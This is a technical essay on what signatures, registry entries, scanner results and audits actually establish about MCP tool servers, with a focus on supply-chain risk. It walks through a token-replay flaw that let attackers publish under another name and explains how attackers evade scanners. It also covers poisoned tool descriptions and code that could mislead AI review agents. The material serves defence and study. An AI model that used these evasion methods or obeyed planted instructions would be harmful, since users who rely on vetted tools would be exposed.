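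Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes published versions as immutable, but the moderation policy lets maintainers overwrite an entry in extreme cases. Without signatures or a public log, an outsider would have to save copies of the entries to notice a change.

If the MCP Registry listed calendar-tools, the listing would not count as a registry attestation, because the countersignature in the example has to come from the registry that hosts the file. The publisher could link to that countersignature in the listing's custom metadata, for which the MCP Registry allows 4 kilobytes, and a verifier would then check the countersignature as usual.

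### How a registry could vouch for the wrong publisher

A registry's claim about a name is only as reliable as its login system. In May 2026 the MCP Registry's maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-44428, that could have let an attacker publish under someone else's name. OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026) reproduces the official advisory.

The flaw affected publishers who used GitHub's automated workflows. The short-lived token that identifies a workflow includes an "audience", a field that specifies which service should accept the token. The registry's software always requested the audience `mcp-registry`, whichever registry the publisher was logging in to. Every registry that ran the software accepted that audience, so a token for one also worked on the others.

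Suppose Alice publishes a server to a test registry that an attacker controls:

1. Alice's workflow gets a token from GitHub and sends it to the test registry.
2. Before the token expires, the attacker sends it to the official registry.
3. The official registry sees a genuine GitHub token with the expected audience and Alice's account name.
4. It gives the attacker permission to publish under `io.github.alice/`.

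The attacker could then list a malicious server as Alice's. The check for package control would not prevent this, because the attacker could put Alice's server name in the annotation of their own container image. If the registry had signed its entries, its signature would have been valid even though the entry falsely named Alice as the publisher.

The practical risk was small, because the attacker first needed a victim who published to another registry. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.1, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation as of 15 May. Version 1.7.6 of the registry software fixed the flaw. The advisory recommends a different audience for each registry, so that a token for one does not work at the others.

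A second flaw affected the link between a name and a package. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026) explains that the MCP Registry reads a container image's annotation by contacting another registry. If that registry returned a rate-limit error, the MCP Registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. Publishers could therefore list images they didn't control under their own names. The maintainers fixed this in version 1.7.9.

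A verifier can guard against both kinds of error by comparing the registry's entry with the package's build provenance. In Alice's case, the entry would carry her account name, but any provenance for the attacker's image would name a repository outside her account. With the second flaw, the entry would name the person who listed the image, and the provenance would name the project that built it. The comparison works only if the package has provenance. If the server's name is based on a domain instead of a GitHub account, the verifier also needs to know which repository belongs to that domain's owner.

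## What does a scanner's valid signature establish?

The scan of calendar-tools 2.3.0 has a valid signature from a scanner in the user's trust root. That signature supports only the claim that this scanner, at this version and with these rules, examined the file with this digest at this time and reported these findings.

A valid signature doesn't show that the scanner's findings are correct. A scanner can overlook a password stealer or raise a false alarm about a harmless server, and it signs the result either way. For each scan, a verifier should therefore record separately whether the signature passed its checks and what the scanner found. Bernstein's strict mode, for example, blocks a server for either a bad signature or a finding rated "critical", but not for a finding rated "high".

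### What a scan attestation should contain

Sigstore's Cosign tool has a format for signed vulnerability scans. A record can include the scan's settings, the versions of the scanner and its database of known flaws, the result, and the start and finish times. The specification labels only the two times as required, and it makes the scanner's version and database optional. The later in-toto vulnerability type, as documented on pkg.go.dev, adds a severity for each finding but has no field for the settings.

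A well-formed record can therefore contain very little. *Cosign Vulnerability Attestation*, a guide for users of the open-source scanner Trivy, gives an example record in which the settings and database version are blank. The start and finish times, in July 2022, are identical to the microsecond, while the result inside is dated August 2021. This is only a documentation example, but the guide's next step is to sign a file of this kind.

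The guide also uses two separate commands, one for Trivy to write its results to a file and another for Cosign to sign that file. Someone could edit the file in between, so the signature identifies the party that ran the scan, but readers must trust that party about which scanner produced the results. Running both commands in a public automated workflow, and signing with the workflow's identity, would make the results harder to fake because anyone could read the steps.

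None of these formats has a field for what the scanner did not examine. in-toto's test result type comes closest, since it lists which tests passed, warned or failed. A reader who knows the scanner's full set of tests can work out which are missing, but can't tell whether a test covered every file.

Scanners routinely skip some code. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP Registry, but read at most 40 files from each repository and 200 KB of each file. These limits are sensible in a large survey, and Kraishan states them. But if a signed scan of one package had the same limits, an attacker could use them to hide code unless the record listed the skipped files.

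Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, describes three states: the scanner found something, it found nothing, or it never looked. Every dashboard Schipper had seen showed the last two in green.

A useful scan attestation would have these fields, shown here with invented entries:

| Field | Example | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact digest | `b94d...` | The result applies to this file only |
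| Scanner and version | Example Scanner 5.2 | Versions differ in what they detect |
| Rules and database | Digest of the rules, date of last update | The scan can't include flaws published later |
| Settings | Skip files over 200 KB | A setting can switch off a check |
| Examined | Source files, tool descriptions | Each method misses different problems |
| Not examined | Running server, two large files | Separates "found nothing" from "never looked" |
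| Start and finish times | Two timestamps | The verifier may set a maximum age |
| Findings | Rule, severity and location of each | Readers can apply their own threshold |
| Pass mark | Fail on "high" or "critical" | "Passed" has no fixed meaning without it |

The calendar-tools record shown earlier has only the digest and the word PASSED. It is a valid attestation, but it doesn't show whether the scanner read the code, the tool descriptions or both.

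### Static analysis of the code

Static analysis examines code without running it. The simplest kind searches the text for risky patterns. Bernstein looks for four kinds of flaw this way, such as passing unchecked text to the system's command shell. According to its documentation, parsing the code's structure would be more precise but would work only on Python, while MCP servers are also written in Node, Go and Rust. None of Bernstein's patterns would match the line in postmark-mcp that copied users' mail, because setting a blind-copy address is normal for a mail program.

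How often a pattern is right depends on what it looks for. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand, 42 of each kind:

| Finding | Genuine, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Dependency with no fixed version | 39 |
| User's credential passed on to another service | 33 |
| Server open to the network without a login | 30 |
| Request to an unchecked address | 30 |
| Badly stored password or key | 16 |
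| Broader permissions than the task needs | 10 |
| Attacker's text can run as a command | 7 |

A scanner can spot a missing version number by reading a single line, but to tell whether an attacker can get text into a command, it has to trace that text to its source, which may be several files away. After correcting for false alarms, Kraishan lowered the estimated share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%.

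Kraishan also read 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and judged that two had a real problem. This low miss rate applies only to the kinds of flaw in the scanner's catalogue. Kraishan labelled the results alone, so nobody could measure how often a second reader would have disagreed.

More elaborate scanners follow data through the program. According to *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which presents a scanner called SCAN-MCP, Cisco's mcp-scanner traces data across files and uses a language model to check the code against its stated purpose. SCAN-MCP also maps connections between tools, which can reveal risks that checking each tool separately would miss, as when one tool reads private files and another sends mail.

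Language models can read code too, but their findings need checking. In Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All*, an agent built on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities across 19,000 MCP servers. A second agent removed obvious hallucinations, which left just over 15,000. A third agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, checked a random 2,287 of those and kept only 438, or 19%, for people to review. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are a poor guide to AI scans today. A signed AI scan should still name the model and describe any filtering, because the number of findings depended heavily on both.

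A scanner can also examine the wrong code. *Someone Cloned an Oura Ring MCP Server and Poisoned the Supply Chain* (Stafford, 2026) describes how attackers copied a server that connects AI assistants to data from a health-tracking ring. The code in their repository largely matched the original, but they put malware in the release archive, as disguised code inside a text file. A scanner could have honestly signed a clean result for the repository while users downloaded the archive with the malware. The scanner has to examine the file that users install and compute the digest from it. Stafford, who is building a scanning service, adds that common code scanners have no rule for disguised code in a text file, so even a scan of the archive might have missed it.

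### Inspection of tool descriptions

Scanners also search tool names, descriptions and schemas for instructions aimed at the model, but legitimate descriptions contain such instructions too. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) examined 433 tools on 33 local servers. Pattern matching produced 27 detections, and Cankurt judged six of them to be real concerns. Eight of the 27 were labelled prompt injections, but all eight were ordinary directions such as "You MUST call this function first". Another nine were for functions that a single browser-control server offers by design, such as taking screenshots.

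This method can't detect an attack that isn't in the descriptions. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. The scanner mcp-scan, from the security firm Invariant Labs, detected four of them, all with poisoned descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also had limited success. Both results date from September 2025, so newer versions may do better.

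Kraishan's scanner found no poisoned descriptions, and Kraishan puts the upper limit at 0.027% of the 14,353 servers. That limit is too low because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 repositories, so it had no descriptions to inspect for most servers. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 repositories gives a limit of about 0.09%. Both limits cover only openly worded instructions, since Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner's patterns would miss disguised ones.

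### Tests of a running server

A scanner can also start the server and test how it responds. ZAP (2026), an open-source program for testing web applications, connects to an MCP server, lists everything it offers and sends each tool a realistic sample request. It then checks the replies for known problems and sends altered requests that imitate attacks. ZAP can also fuzz the server by sending many unusual inputs to check whether any cause a fault.

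Such tests examine the server as it runs. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers on the open internet, notes that running servers can differ from the code in their repositories because of version mismatches, wrapper programs and operators' settings.

But a tool can do other things and still return a normal reply. For example, a mail tool that secretly copies each message can still report that it sent the mail correctly. To catch this, the tester has to watch what the program does on the machine. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded programs' requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or sending data, while an agent used its tools. Their tests included 31 real MCP servers to which they had added malicious code. The recordings helped tell attacks from normal work, and combining them with the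 tool list and the agent's transcript generally worked better than using the recordings alone or the list and transcript alone.

Malicious code that never runs during the test leaves no such trace. King and colleagues' detectors did worse when the results included sessions in which the malicious material was present but the agent never used it. Trial runs also missed nearly half of the disguised malicious releases in the experiment by Aun and colleagues.

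### When scanners flag almost every server

The largest test of MCP scanners so far is from July 2026. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) built MCPZoo, a collection of 113,927 servers, 64,611 of them distinct. Most public servers exist only as code in a repository and can need particular software and settings to run, so a group of AI agents worked out what each server needed, tried to start it, diagnosed any failure and repaired the setup. The researchers then checked that servers worked by exchanging real MCP messages with them. More than 37,288 servers could be tested while running. *MCPZoo* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection's first release, which had a little over ten thousand running servers.

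Existing scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. Chen and colleagues call these signals unreliable because fewer than half of the alerts in a hand-checked sample were correct, and the scanners gave inconsistent results.

Half or more of the servers could still be risky, because one server can set off several alerts and needs only one correct alert to count as risky. Checking alerts also measures only false alarms, not how many harmful servers the scanners passed. Even if the 96.89% figure were accurate, it would be of little practical use, since a host that refused every flagged server would refuse about 97 in 100.

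Scanners disagree about other agent software too. *After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners of OpenClaw skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. All three had covered 61,990 skills, and they disagreed about whether to flag 23,702 of them. The researchers then judged a sample themselves, weighted to represent a pool of 276 cases. The scanners detected between 22% and 61% of the cases that deserved a flag. Among the cases that no scanner had flagged, 24% deserved one. These rates come from a small pool and may not hold for all skills, but they are a reason not to treat three clean scans as proof of safety.

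### A scanner that passes most servers

Schipper runs a scanner called MCP Observatory, which held 74,101 servers on 6 September 2026 and placed 63% of them in its lowest risk band. Schipper has an interest in showing that this scanner is more careful than others. The post is still useful because it sorts the scanner's own output by how much evidence there is for it:

| Schipper's label | Basis | Example |
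|---|---|---|
| Attested (proven) | A record that others can verify | 2,122 servers have a build attestation |
| Reported (relayed) | The word of a registry or directory | 18,946 servers have a signal from the official registry |
| Inferred (guessed) | A pattern, keyword or score | 45,525 safety findings on 17,852 servers |

The guesses far outnumber the build attestations, and more than half of the 45,525 findings are the same low-severity code pattern. A clean result can be equally weak evidence. The scanner raised no permission flag on 82% of the servers whose tools it had captured, which Schipper interprets as a keyword search that found no keywords. MCP Observatory replaces a good grade with "insufficient evidence" if the scanner never read the server's source, which applied to 1,944 servers.

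A valid signature on the calendar-tools scan proves that the scanner reported a clean result. The result is still a guess based on patterns, so signing a scan doesn't move its findings from "inferred" to "attested". A verifier that treated every signed statement as proven would make the guess look stronger than it is.

Schipper's 63% and the 96.89% in *Rethinking MCP Security* are compatible because each depends on where the scanner sets its cutoff. Other counts vary just as widely. Kraishan's scanner found something on 15.2% of servers, and Schipper's on 24%. Li and Gao, whose study Kraishan cites, identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or 1.2%. Kraishan suggests that such differences may reflect scanner calibration as much as differences between the servers. Two scanners that disagree about a server may both be correct if one finds a flaw in the code and the other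 finds nothing wrong with the tool descriptions, so Schipper goes too far in arguing that at most one can be right.

### What a flag or a clean result is worth

The value of a scan result depends on three numbers: the share of servers that are malicious (the base rate), the share of malicious servers that the scanner flags (the detection rate), and the share of harmless servers that it flags (the false-alarm rate). Nobody knows the base rate for MCP servers, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

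Suppose 1% of 10,000 servers are malicious, and the scanner has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Passed as clean | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged servers (7.5%) are malicious. The scanner classifies most servers correctly, but so many are harmless that its false alarms outnumber its correct flags by 12 to 1. Of the 8,930 servers it passes, 20 (0.22%) are malicious.

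With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the general formulas are:

```
malicious share of flagged servers = b*d / (b*d + (1-b)*f)
malicious share of passed servers  = b*(1-d) / (b*(1-d) + (1-b)*(1-f))
```

Different inputs change the picture considerably:

| Base rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Malicious among flagged | Malicious among passed |
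|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 0.22% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 25% | 15% | 1.7% | 0.88% |

The bottom row uses rates close to those that *After the Party* measured for the malware-checking service VirusTotal on its pool of skills. More than 99% of the servers that such a scanner passes are harmless, but 99% were harmless before the scan, so a pass reduces the risk only from 1% to 0.88%.

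A flag is more likely to be correct when the problem is common. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a serious weakness, mostly because of careless settings rather than malice. With that base rate and the rates in the top row, about 40% of flags would be correct.

The formulas use average rates, which can mislead when an attacker tries to avoid detection. If the scanner is public, the attacker can run it on a malicious package before release and keep changing the code until it passes. The detection rate for that package is then zero, however well the scanner does on average. A passing scan is therefore better evidence that a package has no careless mistakes than that it has no code from a determined attacker. A second scanner helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses.

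### The scan of calendar-tools 2.3.0

If the calendar-tools scanner had the rates in the top row, its clean result would lower the estimated chance that version 2.3.0 is malicious from 1% to 0.22%. That estimate doesn't apply to 2.3.1, whose risk also depends on what changed. A clean scan of postmark-mcp 1.0.15 would have been correct but given no warning about 1.0.16.

Outdated results are common. Schipper counted 20,417 stale grades and 43,583 current ones in MCP Observatory. For calendar-tools, the verifier should report a valid, clean scan of 2.3.0 and no scan of 2.3.1. The old result would be more useful if the scanner had also recorded a digest for each file in the package. The user could then see which files were unchanged, although a new file can still make an old one behave differently.

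The obvious remedy is to scan 2.3.1 too, which takes little effort because the scan is automated. The scanner should run the old rules as well as any new ones. If 2.3.1 fails a rule that 2.3.0 passed under the same scanner version and settings, the cause is probably something that changed between the two versions, so a human reviewer knows where to start.

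## What does an auditor's valid signature establish?

An auditor's valid signature proves that this auditor signed this conclusion about this file. It doesn't show how much work went into the conclusion, and it would look the same whether the auditor spent a week reading the code or ten minutes filling in a form.

No auditor has signed anything about calendar-tools 2.3.1, but suppose two firms had each looked at it and approved it:

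| Field | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Two named engineers | The firm's name only |
| Exact version | Digest `7c1e...` | Digest `7c1e...` |
| Scope | Source code, tool descriptions, direct dependencies | The publisher's answers to 20 questions |
| Criteria | No hidden data transfers, no access the tools don't need | The project has a security contact and a release process |
| Depth | Both engineers read every line | Nobody opened the code |
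| Date | Start and end of the review | Day of signing |
| Conclusion | Passed, with a note about one broad permission | Passed |

If the signed records contained only the digest and the word PASSED, a verifier couldn't tell these audits apart. The records also need to state what the auditor examined (the scope), what the auditor checked for (the criteria) and how thoroughly the auditor checked (the depth). The digest identifies the exact code audited, so readers can tell that the approval doesn't cover later code.

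Attested Tool-Server Admission, Metere's proposal for live servers, reduces all this to one word in its signed document, an optional `verification` field that gives the producer's verification level, such as "tested". The field doesn't show who tested the server or how, and none of the host's eight checks uses it.

### Shared audits in cargo-vet

The Rust programming language has a working model in cargo-vet, a tool that checks whether a project, or someone the project trusts, has audited every outside package it uses. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* explains that people rarely audit open-source dependencies because it is too much work, so the tool lets projects share their audits.

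According to Mozilla's *Audit Entries*, each audit must name its criteria. It must also contain exactly one of these fields:

| Field | What the auditor certifies |
|---|---|
| `version` | This whole version meets the criteria |
| `delta` | The change from one version to another preserves them |
| `violation` | These versions do not meet them |

Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two standards. A package is "safe-to-run" if a developer can run it on a workstation without it doing anything surprising, such as reading unrelated files or mining cryptocurrency. The stricter "safe-to-deploy" means the package won't introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input.

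Neither standard requires a full review of the program's logic, but the stricter one requires the auditor to understand all "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its safety checks, and all uses of powerful functions such as file access. Readers who know the definition therefore know the minimum depth of the audit. Neither standard mentions instructions hidden in tool descriptions, so auditors of tool servers would need an additional standard.

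Delta audits make it practical to audit frequent releases. If someone had audited calendar-tools 2.3.0, an auditor could examine the change to 2.3.1 and combine the two results. Reading only the changed lines may not be enough, because Mozilla requires the auditor to know enough about the old version to be sure that the new one still meets the criteria. Nobody has audited 2.3.0, and a clean scan can't replace an audit, so the first audit of calendar-tools would have to cover a whole version.

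A signed delta audit would need the digests of both versions, with the new file's digest in the subject field and the old file's in the predicate. If the auditor listed both as subjects, a verifier would treat the record as an approval of the old version too.

cargo-vet also shows how to limit auditors to what they are qualified to judge. In Google's operating system project Fuchsia, any trusted developer may certify a package as safe to run or deploy, but only designated experts may rate the risk of its unsafe code. The exception is a package with no unsafe code, which any trusted developer may put in the lowest risk class. A verifier's trust root could set similar limits, for example by accepting one firm's audits of database access but not its audits of cryptography.

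The format is less useful as a model for signatures because its documented fields include no digest, date or signature, and the reviewer's name is optional. Readers rely on the project to control who can edit its audit file. Mozilla's *Curating Your Audit Set* recommends a small oversight group if more than five people can approve changes, and warns that when someone submits an audit, "there is no real way to check their work". It suggests accepting audits only from people the project would trust to approve a stranger's code on their own.

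### What a verification summary adds

SLSA's verification summary, the closest existing match for a signed audit, has stronger links to the file and the policy. The current SLSA specification requires the policy's address and recommends including its digest. An auditor should always include the digest. Otherwise, the auditor could sign an audit against one policy and later replace it with a stricter or weaker one at the same address.

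The format makes the time of verification optional, which suits some automated checks but not an audit. If the dependency field is missing, the verifier is making no claim about dependencies, while an empty field means that the artifact has none. An audit format could apply the same rule to tool descriptions and other parts that an auditor might not have examined.

An auditor who reviewed only the code can enter `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_UNEVALUATED` to avoid making a claim about the build. SLSA compares one such use to traditional code signing, because the user leaves the whole decision to the verifier. It also warns that a summary gives no protection if an attacker or a dishonest employee controls the verifier.

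In version 1.2, SLSA (2025) added a Source Track, which covers threats in how people write, review and manage source code. A summary can now report how well a project controls changes to its code. This is useful evidence about the project's process, but not an outside reviewer's opinion of the code.

### Verification levels for agent skills

A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes a verification level for every skill, which determines when the host must ask a person before an irreversible action, such as sending an email:

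| Level | Evidence | When the host asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted signer examined the skill and attests that it stays within its declared capabilities | For actions outside those capabilities |
| Tested | The same, plus a passed test with hostile agents | As for "declared" |
| Formal | A proof that a machine can check | As for "declared" |

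The levels exist because people who have to approve every action soon stop reading what they approve. A signature alone leaves a skill at "unverified", and the host rejects any skill labelled with a higher level than its signer may certify. This would stop a publisher with a low-level key from raising the level of its own skills. But Metere's trust root limits keys only by data sensitivity, so an implementer would have to add a permitted verification level for each key.

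For a skill to reach "tested", a tester must run it with several language-model agents whose instructions push them to delete or alter files. The tester then compares the file changes with the host's log. Every change must match an action that the host approved and carried out, and every such action must match a change.

Metere built this comparison and tried it in 27,000 simulated runs. It passed all 5,400 clean runs and detected the fault in all 21,600 others, but those faults were of the four kinds the method is meant to find, such as a change missing from the log. The result shows that the comparison works as designed, but not how often a skill that reaches "tested" is safe. The method checks which file changed but not what the agent wrote in it, and it can miss a skill that reads a calendar and secretly sends it elsewhere.

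### Proofs that the host can check

In the companion paper *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) supplies a method for the "formal" level. It combines three checks:

1. A program analyses the skill's scripts and lists every capability they could use. The list must not go beyond what the skill declares.
2. The host's code blocks any request from the model for an undeclared capability.
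3. A search through possible sequences of requests looks for one that would change something without a matching log entry.

The skill comes with the results, and the host runs all three checks again before accepting the skill. The host therefore doesn't have to trust the person who produced the proof, although it still relies on the checking software. In the paper's worked example, the first check finds that a skill for summarising web pages also makes undeclared writes to a cache folder.

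The software passes 53 unit tests and comes with a demonstration skill, but its default version is weaker than the theory. The proof assumes an analyser that never misses a capability, while the default analyser searches the scripts for known patterns and could miss an unfamiliar way of opening a file. The default search also tries every sequence. Metere considers this feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight requests, or about 214 million sequences, but a typical host would need to cover about 100 requests. More powerful tools can replace both the analyser and the search, and the host's own log check is supposed to catch problems in longer sessions.

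Even a complete proof would cover only which capabilities a skill uses. A line in postmark-mcp copied users' mail to an extra recipient through the same mail service as the legitimate messages, so the package could have stayed within a declared permission to contact that service. A person would have to judge whether the extra recipient should have been on those messages.

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) proposes a repository that would check each module's origin and dependencies automatically, have human auditors inspect its sensitive code, run it in a sandbox, and then publish it with an assurance level. Several people would have to review each module, partly in response to the xz-utils backdoor. The paper lists no implementation or trial among its contributions.

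### Attestable Audit

Some publishers won't show their source code to an auditor's customers, so those customers can't repeat the audit. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) addresses this with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program from the machine's operator. The hardware can sign a digest of the running program together with the program's output.

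Suppose a company sells a closed-source calendar server:

1. The company puts the source code into a build program in protected hardware. The hardware signs a certificate that links the digest of the source to the digest of the finished server.
2. The company puts the same source into an audit program, also in protected hardware. This program runs its tests, and the hardware signs a second certificate with the source's digest, the audit settings and the results.
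3. The user receives both certificates but not the source.
4. The user computes the digests of the build and audit programs from their public releases, and checks that genuine hardware ran exactly these programs.
5. The user checks that both certificates name the same source and build settings, and that the build certificate names the server in question.

This prevents the company from altering the results without invalidating the certificate, whereas someone can edit the results of an ordinary scan before signing them. Matching the certificate to a remote server also requires hardware evidence from the live machine, which a later section covers.

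The user still has to trust several things, including the hardware and its maker's signing system. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current hardware with equipment that costs less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key could forge certificates, so Imamura recommends running the programs at a neutral company, such as a cloud provider, where neither the publisher nor the user can touch the machine.

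The build and audit programs must also be trustworthy. Their code or finished files have to be public so that outsiders can inspect them, and someone has to actually do so. A certificate doesn't make a weak test stronger, and it doesn't cover outside libraries that the server loads only when it runs.

A publisher can also run many audits and show only the good results. Imamura therefore advises users to specify in advance which audit settings they require. Even then, a dishonest publisher could keep changing the code until it passed, as is possible with any public scanner.

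Imamura has built only part of the design. The prototype runs on Intel hardware, checks the syntax of a Python script, and scans it with Bandit, an existing security tool. It produces a signed certificate containing the results and the script's digest. The prototype doesn't include the build program or the chain of checks that a user would perform, and the paper reports no test of how well the method detects malicious code.

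Attestable Audit is a better way to sign a scan, but it doesn't produce an audit, because programs do all the analysis and no person takes responsibility for the conclusion.

### Docker's MCP Catalog and review by AI

Docker's MCP Catalog combines building, listing and reviewing. Docker (2025) describes two classes of server. Docker controls the build of servers labelled "Built by Docker", signs the result and keeps scanning it for vulnerabilities. For community-built servers, the publisher builds and maintains the container image.

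According to the *MCP Toolkit FAQs*, Docker checks servers from outside registries by building the code in a temporary environment, testing whether the server starts and works, and confirming that it can list its tools. A server that steals data could pass all of these checks. Docker calls its security measures "best-effort" and "not yet exhaustive".

Updates get a deeper review. Every night, an automated process checks the servers that Docker builds for new commits and proposes an update. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, then examine the changes for risky or malicious behaviour. Their sample report, on 23 commits to a toolkit from the payments company Stripe, gives the first and last commit, the type of review and an overall risk level of "medium".

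That report contains much of what an audit attestation needs, including the scope and the exact version. But in Docker's example of checking a signed image, the output shows only the commit and the signature checks. A user would have to find the review of that commit separately.

An audit needs an accountable reviewer, so the agents' reports on their own count as scans. The agents can consider what the code is for, which many other scanners can't, and current models may find flaws that a hurried person would overlook. But the code they read may contain instructions meant to mislead them. Docker limits the damage by running the agents without internet access or passwords and letting them write only a report and labels. A manipulated agent could still label a malicious update as low risk.

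In December 2025, people at Docker read the reports and made the final decision. If one of those people signed a conclusion after examining the agents' findings, that would be an audit, and its depth field should mention the AI review. Docker planned to eventually approve most updates automatically, and those approvals would be scan results.

### Who pays, and who chooses the scope

Docker may build a server, distribute it, scan it and decide whether to approve an update. It also wants the catalogue to grow, and offers the community-built class partly to speed that growth. This doesn't show that its reviews are lenient, but a user who sees four favourable statements from Docker is still relying on a single company.

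Stacklok's *Inside Dockyard* describes how the company repackages servers as signed containers and checks each server with Cisco's scanners before publication. Because Cisco writes the scanners, Stacklok is less able to adjust the rules to suit itself. But if Stacklok signed the scan results, users would still have to trust it to have run the scanners properly. For independent evidence, Cisco would have to run the scan and sign the result with its own key.

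A publisher that pays for an audit can choose a lenient firm, exclude the riskiest code from the scope, or keep a bad report private. A customer that pays has more reason to want the truth, but may limit the scope to its own needs.

cargo-vet has a good answer to this. Companies audit packages they intend to run themselves, so a careless audit puts their own systems at risk, and others can then reuse the work. It doesn't guarantee independence, because Mozilla allows organisations to certify their own packages. Mozilla reasons that audits are for extending an organisation's approval to code it didn't write, and its own code already has that approval. Requiring audits from several organisations is only a possible future feature.

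An audit attestation should therefore also state who paid for the audit, who set its scope, and any other role the auditor has for the same server, because a verifier can't work these facts out from the keys. The auditor could lie about them, but customers would then have a signed false statement to use as evidence against the firm.

### Is a separate auditor worth having?

The main argument against a separate auditor role is cost. Tool servers change often, and most small projects will never pay for a full review, so a verifier that always showed an auditor's row would usually show it empty. Users would learn to ignore it. Publishers might also buy the cheapest checklist to fill the row, which would be worse than leaving it empty. As AI reviewers improve, they may find most of what a human auditor would find, at a price low enough to review every release.

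Cheap AI review weakens the case for having people read every line of code, but somebody still has to decide what behaviour is acceptable. A scanner can report that calendar-tools reads every event in the user's calendar. Whether the tool should have that access depends on what it is for and what users have been told. An auditor can make that judgement and sign it, and can lose business if the judgement turns out to be careless.

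The auditor's role is worth keeping separate for servers that handle money, private messages or company data. Most other servers can do without an audit, and a verifier should be able to admit them under tighter limits instead of treating the missing audit as a failure. If there is an audit, the verifier should show its scope and depth beside the result, so that a questionnaire isn't presented as equivalent to a code review.

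## Is the server that runs the one that was signed?

All the signatures on calendar-tools 2.3.1 refer to one file, whose digest begins with 7c1e. The server that the agent ends up using can still contain other code, for any of these reasons:

- The installer downloads further packages that calendar-tools needs, and the signatures don't cover them.
- The host asks for the signed version, receives something else and doesn't notice.
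- The server is remote, so its operator decides what to run and the host never sees the code.

### Dependencies that change under a fixed version

A package usually contains its own code and a list of its dependencies, the other packages it needs. The list often allows a range of versions for each dependency. Suppose calendar-tools accepts any 4.x version of a library for reading dates. Two people who install calendar-tools 2.3.1 a week apart could get different versions of that library, even though their calendar-tools files are identical and have the same valid signatures. The library runs in the same process as the rest of the server, so a malicious version could read everything that calendar-tools can. Build provenance can list the dependencies used in the build, but the user's installer selects versions separately, and they may differ from those on that list.

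Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports measurements that the network security company Corelight made on one of its own workstations. A server set to run one exact release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks, though nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit itself.

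The workstation started its servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs Python packages. One community project had a lockfile with a digest for every dependency, but uvx ignored it and used the package's own dependency list. Each time uvx rebuilt the server's environment, it could therefore pick new versions of about 60 packages from PyPI. Most starts reused a cached environment, but the cache held 19 different builds of the same release, about one for every two days.

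Frequent rebuilds help attackers because a hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours, and every rebuild is another chance to download it. Corelight's servers would have been good targets because in one week they made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

Corelight also reviewed the recommended installation instructions for 35 servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, following the instructions would fetch dependencies from a public registry at every start, or at each installation or image build. The sample is too small and hand-picked to give a rate for all MCP servers, but it shows that the problem isn't confined to one badly configured workstation.

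The changes Corelight saw were ordinary updates, not attacks. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes a case in which attackers published harmful versions of 18 widely used npm packages, including debug and chalk, which the official MCP kit for TypeScript used indirectly. MCP server developers could have been exposed without choosing those packages themselves.

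### Freezing the dependencies

The remedy is to pin every dependency to a digest and make the installer check it. Corelight tried this on five servers. It pinned each one to a commit, installed it once from a lockfile with digests, started the installed copy directly instead of through uvx, and switched off update checks. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages matched the original every time.

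But frozen code misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions uvx would have installed that day, and some were security-sensitive. Someone has to keep the lockfile current. James Lagermann, who found the problem at Corelight, checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night and updates them the next morning if he finds one. The security firm Bishop Fox advises reviewing a package again before moving a pin to a new version. That review matters because a lockfile made during an attack would pin the malicious version.

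Publishers can spare users much of this work by shipping the dependencies inside the signed artifact, as a container image does. One digest then covers everything in the image. The attestation has to identify the finished image, not just the source commit, because two builds of the same commit can fetch different dependencies.

None of this covers code that a server downloads while running. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* (2025), a guide from a security non-profit, recommends using internal package mirrors, blocking direct downloads from the public internet, and limiting plugins' network access. A company can enforce such rules, but few individual users will run their own mirror.

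### Plugin4Shell

A pin also fails if the software that reads it doesn't check what it received. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, reports this flaw in four popular coding agents. The agents install plugins, which can include tool servers, from online marketplaces. A marketplace can pin each plugin to a commit so that every user gets the version a reviewer approved.

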